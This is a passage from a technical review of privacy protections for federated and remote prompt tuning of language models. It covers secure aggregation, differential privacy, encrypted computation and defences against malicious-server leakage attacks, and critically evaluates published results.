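Judging a method's privacy only by what clients send the server makes this exposure easy to miss. In their survey of federated tuning, Guo and colleagues rate prompt tuning through remote interfaces highest for privacy protection among the categories they compare, although they also warn about private inputs.

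The problem also exists outside federated learning. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* gives the example of NVIDIA's NeMo service, where customers share their data with the provider to have a soft prompt tuned. To avoid this, the paper proposes POST, in which the provider compresses its large model into a small one and sends that to the customer. The customer privately tunes a prompt on the small model and returns only the prompt, which the provider adapts to the large model using public text. With Llama 2 and film reviews, POST reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 78.7% without a tuned prompt and 94.8% when the provider had the private data.

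The provider could still try membership inference on the returned prompt. POST also protects only the texts used for tuning, so a hospital that then uses the large model has to send it every new note, unless it can run the model under encryption.

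## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

A hospital in a federated project has to protect its notes from several parties, and no single technique protects against all of them. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Differential privacy limits what a message or a finished prompt can reveal about one record, and encrypted computation hides the text from a remote model provider. Some of these techniques add only a little traffic, while others reduce accuracy or take hours of computation.

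### How masks cancel in a sum

Secure aggregation relies on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose two hospitals hold the values 20 and 30, and the server should learn only the sum. The hospitals agree on a secret random number, 85, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so values wrap around like a two-digit counter. Hospital 1 subtracts the secret and sends 20 − 85 = −65, which wraps to 35. Hospital 2 adds it and sends 30 + 85 = 115, which wraps to 15. The server adds 35 and 15 and gets 50. It learns nothing from either message alone, because every starting value was equally likely to produce that message.

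With more clients, every pair shares such a number, called a mask. *DisAgg* (2026) gives the formula for SecAgg, a protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} m_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the server's total and only the sum of the updates remains. A mask has to be as long as the update, but the two clients agree only on a short key, which each expands into the mask with a pseudorandom generator.

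If a client drops out, its partners' masks no longer cancel. The remaining clients then help the server rebuild the missing masks from pieces of the missing client's secret that they received earlier. A server could exploit this by falsely reporting a client as missing, rebuilding its masks and reading its update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prevents this by giving each client a second mask of its own. The other clients help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its individual mask, but never both.

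Masking adds little overhead for ten hospitals, which form 45 pairs. Ten thousand phones would form about 50 million pairs, so a later version, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few neighbours. Total server communication then grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients instead of its square. The Flamingo protocol, which *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) builds on, also lets clients derive fresh masks for each round from secrets they set up once.

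The server still sees the sum of the clients' updates, which can reveal a lot if there are few clients. A malicious server can also get around the masks, as NeuroImprint does, by sending the other clients a model that makes their updates nearly zero.

### Why FedBPT conflicts with secure aggregation

In Sun and colleagues' FedBPT, the server ranks clients by loss and keeps the half with the lowest losses, so it needs each client's loss separately. Everything else in the server's update is a sum over the selected clients: their prompt vectors, their squared step lengths, and the products that reshape the covariance matrix. A version compatible with secure aggregation therefore only has to replace the ranking. There are at least three ways to do this, but there appears to be no published test of any of them.

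The simplest option is to send the losses openly. The server announces which clients it has selected, and only those clients send their vectors, which are masked. This hides the individual prompts but not the losses, which are probably the more revealing part of a FedBPT message.

Clients could also weight their own results. Client $k$ computes $w_k = e^{-F_k/\tau}$, where $F_k$ is its loss and $\tau$ is a constant shared by all clients, and sends $w_k$ and $w_k z_k$ under masks. The server divides the sum of the $w_k z_k$ by the sum of the $w_k$ to get an average that favours clients with low losses. For the four clinics in the earlier example, with losses of 0.30, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.65, setting $\tau = 0.1$ gives a new mean of (0.82, 0.52). FedBPT's selection gave (0.8, 0.6), while a plain average gave (0.2, 0.1). Updating the covariance matrix in the same way would add about 125,000 numbers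 to each upload, so it may be better to leave the matrix fixed.

In the third version, all clients test the same candidates. The server draws 20 prompts, each client computes its loss on every one, and secure aggregation adds up the losses for each prompt. The server ranks the prompts by their total loss over everyone's data. This follows FedBPT's stated aim more closely than the original ranking, in which a client can do well just by having easy texts. The federated method of Yin and colleagues is similar, since its server only combines coefficients for shared random directions. The third version is slower, however, because each exchange with the server allows one iteration of the search instead of eight.

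### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy limits leakage from the sum and the finished prompt by requiring that the results look almost the same with or without any one record. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set of outcomes $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

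The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. To see what ε means, suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's note was in the data. Ignoring δ, the result can raise this to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak in the worst case, although training at that level reduced membership inference on soft prompts in practice.

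The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to clip and add noise. For a batch $B$, the client computes

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left[\sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}(g_i, R) + \text{noise}\right]$$

where clipping shortens any gradient longer than $R$ to length $R$, and each entry of the noise has standard deviation $\sigma R$. Suppose $R = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, and two notes have the gradients (3, 4) and (0, 0.5). The first has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8), while the second stays as it is. They add up to (0.6, 1.3). If the noise happens to be (−0.7, 0.4), the client gets (−0.1, 1.7) and divides by two, which gives (−0.05, 0.85).

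The noise has distorted the direction badly only because the batch is so small. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 for two notes and 0.001 for 1,000. Differential privacy therefore causes the least distortion for clients with a lot of data. Longer training also increases the distortion, because four times as many steps require about twice as much noise.

### One record or one client?

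The definition above protects one record. If a patient has ten notes in the hospital's data, the guarantee for all ten together can be as weak as 10ε. A hospital would do better to treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient.

Client-level privacy goes further and hides a client's entire contribution. The client, or a server it trusts, clips the whole update instead of each record's gradient. This suits phones, where each client holds one person's data and averaging over thousands of clients reduces the effect of the noise. With only three hospitals, noise large enough to hide one hospital's whole contribution would obscure most of the result.

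It also matters who adds the noise. A trusted server can add it once to the sum, which protects the clients from one another and from anyone who sees the finished model. If clients don't trust the server, each has to add noise before sending, and the average of ten updates is then about three times as noisy. Secure aggregation avoids most of this increase because it shows the server only the total, so each client can add just a small share of the noise.

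Noise that the client adds also protects against malicious servers, because its limit on leakage holds for any model or prompt the server sends. Wang and Li note that commonly used differential privacy failed against SEER, the secret-decoder attack from *Hiding in Plain Sight*. This suggests that the noise in those tests was too small to give a strong guarantee.

### Adding noise to a single number

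Ordinary private training adds noise to every entry of the gradient. Zeroth-order methods can add it to a single number, because only the slope along the random direction they test depends on the data. For example, a FedKSeed client that found a slope of −0.2 for seed 7 could add noise of 0.05 and send the seed with the noisy slope, −0.15.

*Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Finetuning* (2024) and *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2024) both use this idea. It makes clipping much easier, since the client limits one number per example instead of storing and shortening a separate gradient for each. It also makes the strictest form of the guarantee, with δ = 0, more practical. That form typically uses noise scaled to the sum of a gradient's absolute entries, which can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the gradient's ordinary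 length in $d$ dimensions but equals it for a single number.

The method doesn't avoid the usual inefficiency of zeroth-order search. *DPZero* (2023) proves that the number of trainable weights hardly affects how fast training progresses if the loss is low-rank, meaning roughly that it curves in only a few directions. The proof covers steps that use all the data and leaves small batches to future work. Its experiments use RoBERTa and OPT, another family of language models. *Private Fine-tuning* warns that zeroth-order training performs poorly on some tasks even without noise.

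### Is there a private version of FedBPT?

As of December 2026, FedBPT appears to have no differentially private version. Building one would be simple in principle, because a client draws its candidate prompts at random and its data affects only their scores. The client could clip each text's score and add noise to the averages. The ranking, the new mean and the step lengths would then need no further protection.

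However, the noise would overwhelm the search at the scale of FedBPT's experiments. With the default settings, a client scores 40 candidates and one final mean per round, or 2,050 prompts in 50 rounds. If it clips each text's score to between 0 and 1 and aims for ε = 8 over the whole run, then by a standard calculation the noise needs a standard deviation about 31 times the most that one text can change the average score. With eight texts, the standard deviation is 3.9, although the score can't exceed 1. With 1,000 texts, it falls to 0.03, which might be small enough for the search to work.

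The closest existing method, *DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is designed for one data owner and prompts made of real words. A language model writes variations of the current best prompts without seeing any private data. In each of three rounds, the method tests six prompts, each on ten of 200 private examples, and adds noise to the scores. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it scored 88.1% at ε ≤ 0.71, compared with 49.5% for an earlier private method and 95.0% for a method without privacy protection.

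These results are weaker evidence for private search than they seem. With the published settings, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, while the scores range from 0 to 1. A prompt with 90% accuracy would beat one with 50% only about 61% of the time. Most of the accuracy probably comes from the language model writing good candidates, not from choosing among them with private data. FedBPT couldn't rely on this, because its random vectors don't start out as sensible instructions.

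### FedSEPT: adding noise to fewer numbers

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* presents FedSEPT, a method from July 2026 that reduces the number of values needing noise. Each client has four soft prompts and builds each one as

$$P = A B_0 + R$$

where $A$ is a small matrix that the clients share, $B_0$ is a fixed public matrix, and $R$ is a private part that never leaves the client. Only the four versions of $A$ need noise. They contain 1,024 numbers in total, compared with 32,768 for four full prompts, so the total length of the noise is about 5.7 times smaller. A small network on the client then decides how much weight to give each prompt for a particular image.

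The researchers tested FedSEPT on 11 image collections with CLIP, mostly at ε = 1. They measured accuracy on each client's own classes and on the other clients' classes, then combined the two scores. On pet photographs, FedSEPT scored 90.2, compared with 70.4 for the next best method. Without the private part $R$, FedSEPT scored 73.5. Much of its advantage on this dataset therefore came from values that the clients neither share nor protect with noise.

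The researchers also tested a stronger membership attack than the one on uploaded prompts described earlier, letting the attacker also query the client's finished model. The attack's AUC fell from 0.947 without noise to 0.552–0.579 with noise at ε between 0.25 and 1. They also tried gradient inversion on 16 photographs. CLIP put 15 of the reconstructions in the same class as the originals without noise, and none at ε = 1. In both cases, the reconstructions were poor at the pixel level.

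The privacy proof appears to have a gap. Clients train $R$ without noise, so changing one photograph changes $R$, which alters the gradients of all the other photographs in later steps. The proof accounts only for the change in that photograph's own gradient, so the true ε may be higher than stated. The tests also provide no direct evidence about text, because they used only images and relied on CLIP's comparison of images with descriptions.

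### Tuning a prompt on encrypted text

Neither secure aggregation nor noise on the updates helps when the model provider receives the text itself. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read. *SecP-Tuning* does this by splitting every number into two random-looking shares. For example, the client could split 7 into 58 and 49, which add up to 7 modulo 100, and send one share to each of two servers. The servers can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them.

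The method tunes a prompt as follows:

1. The client places its prompt vectors before the embeddings of its text and splits everything into shares. The model's owner does the same with the weights.
2. The two servers run the model together on the shares.
3. They return shares of the output, which the client adds up to get the scores.
4. The client computes the loss and runs CMA-ES on its own machine, without encryption.

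Black-box tuning suits this arrangement because it avoids back-propagation, which is very slow on shares. However, CMA-ES requires sorting and matrix operations that the encryption software can't easily perform. The researchers also replaced the model's softmax, the function that sets attention weights, with an approximation that requires fewer messages. For one text of 512 tokens, avoiding back-propagation cut the time to 174 seconds, and the approximation cut it further to 55 seconds.

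| Method, RoBERTa-large | Time for one 512-token text | Time for film reviews | Traffic for film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 652 s | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB |
| Soft prompt with gradients | 882 s | 86.2 h | 149.4 TB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | 55 s | 8.8 h | 14.2 TB |

The headline speed-ups of about 12 and 16 times come from the second column. Over the whole film-review task, the speed-ups were 7.5 and 9.8 times. The news-topic task required 10.4 hours and 19.7 terabytes. Ordinary Black-Box Tuning took ten minutes on film reviews, so encryption is still very slow, even with a small model and 16 training examples per class. A FedBPT client makes 648 forward passes per round. At 55 seconds per 512-token pass, these would take about ten hours, although film reviews are much shorter than 512 tokens.

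Some of the reported traffic figures are hard to interpret. Processing one long text reportedly moved 56.5 gigabytes in 55 seconds, but the test network could carry only 3 gigabits per second, so the transfer should have taken at least 75 seconds even with both directions in full use. The reported client upload of 12 kilobytes per query also looks too low, because shares of the embeddings for a single 47-token text take up about 385 kilobytes per server at eight bytes per number.

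Black-box tuning with encryption had an average accuracy of 76.6 over five tasks, compared with 75.3 without encryption and 79.9 for full fine-tuning. On business reviews, however, accuracy fell from 91.5% without encryption to 85.2% with it, possibly because of the approximate attention.

The protection depends on the two servers following the protocol and not colluding. If they combine their shares, they can read everything. In a federated project, the client would also need to protect the tuned prompt before sharing it.

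### Checking what the server sends

Clients can try to detect an altered model before training on it. The simplest check, which adds no overhead, is for the client's software to define the model's structure itself. Standard loading functions then either report an error or ignore any layers the server has added. This wouldn't stop *MineGrad*, which changes only the parameter values.

Wang and Li propose a more general test. The client trains for five steps on 128 of its own examples and records the averages, spread and largest values of the weights in a few vulnerable layers. It then looks for sharp deviations from their recent values. The test took less than a second on a powerful graphics card. For ResNet-18, an image network, the deviation scores of an unaltered model stayed below 4,000, while one attack produced scores of nearly 100 billion. A server that knew about the test could try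 subtler changes. The published results also don't show how well the test works on language models.

FedBPT clients couldn't use this test because they don't compute gradients, but they have less to check. They can generate the matrix $A$ from a seed they choose together and reject a step length far below the previous one, but they can't tell whether an unusual starting prompt came from an honest search.

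*TriShield*, a defence against NeuroImprint, assumes that the client controls its own training code and has some public text similar to its private text. It has three layers:

1. Before training, the client looks for adapter neurons with nearly identical or nearly constant weights and resets them to ordinary random values.
2. It computes a few gradients on public text to fill Adam's running averages, without changing the weights. The server doesn't know these averages, so it can't easily work backwards from the update.
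3. After training, the client keeps only the part of its update that lies along the main gradient directions for public text.

The paper's tests can't establish its claim of "zero utility loss". In one test with GPT-2 and 15 private sentences, the third layer kept about 12% of the gradient along roughly three directions. Such a restricted update can carry little private text, but it may not train the model much either. The number of correct sentences fell from eight to seven, which is too small a difference to interpret. The large-scale figures for accuracy and recovery are projections.

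The simulated attack was also much smaller than the real one, NeuroImprint. It stored texts in eight LoRA rows, while NeuroImprint used 2,000 neurons in a special adapter that LoRA can't replace. In *TriShield*'s test, the simulated attack recovered no private tokens with up to 1,024 examples. But one modified attack got past the defense's first layer, and it succeeded in four of eight slots when the third layer kept more directions.

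### Larger batches, pruning and more local steps

Some safeguards make recovery harder but don't guarantee against it. Larger batches mix more texts together, but *DAGER*'s results showed that they protect less as models grow. A client with only eight reviews also can't use a large batch.

More local steps did little to stop *DAGER* at a low learning rate. Against a malicious server, their effect depends on the attack. Wang and Li argue that local training soon overwrites the subtle changes that SEER needs, but NeuroImprint still works after many local steps.

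*Pruning* sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) compared pruning with noise and with their own method, NODE, on small photographs and chest X-rays. The table shows the model's accuracy, then the similarity between the original images and those recovered by the CI-Net attack, where 1 means a perfect copy.

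| Defence | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% / 0.99 | 91.2% / 0.95 |
| Pruning (90% on photographs) | 89.7% / 0.85 | 86.1% / 0.36 |
| Small noise | 87.1% / 0.94 | 85.2% / 0.80 |
| Four times as much noise | 85.1% / 0.29 | 85.0% / 0.18 |
| NODE | 90.3% / 0.24 | 89.8% / 0.29 |

Pruning stopped most of the other attacks on photographs, with similarities below 0.04 for three of them. Testing only those attacks would have made pruning look safe. For text, if the client trains the embedding table, pruning also fails to hide that a word occurs unless it removes every entry in that word's row.

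NODE adds noise that is at right angles to the gradient and about five times as long. This preserves the direction of training, which explains the good accuracy. Ren and Zhang also claim a differential privacy guarantee, but the exact right angle lets a curious server test guesses. The server can compute the gradient $g$ for a guessed text and take its dot product with the gradient $g'$ it received. If the guess is correct, $g \cdot g'$ equals $g \cdot g$ exactly, and a wrong guess will almost never pass. This test works best when a client sends the gradient of a single text, and it rules out a guarantee at any finite ε.

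### Matching protections to adversaries

The table assumes that clients use each protection alone. "Other clients" covers anyone who sees only the shared prompt or model.

| Protection | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Other clients | Model provider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | hides single updates, not the sum | weak, since the server can isolate a client | none | none | key exchange; FedBPT needs a new ranking method |
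| Differential privacy, noise added by clients | limits leakage | limits leakage | limits leakage | none | accuracy, especially with little data |
| Differential privacy, noise added by the server | none | none | limits leakage | none | some accuracy |
| Encrypted computation, as in *SecP-Tuning* | none for the updates | none for the updates | none | hides the text if the two servers don't collude | about 9 hours and 14 TB for one small task |
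| Checks on the received model | none | catches some known alterations | none | none | about a second per round in one test |
| Larger batches, pruning, more local steps | partial, no guarantee | depends on the attack | little | none | usually small |
| Model runs on the client's device | none for the updates | none for the updates | none | the provider never receives the text | memory and computing time |
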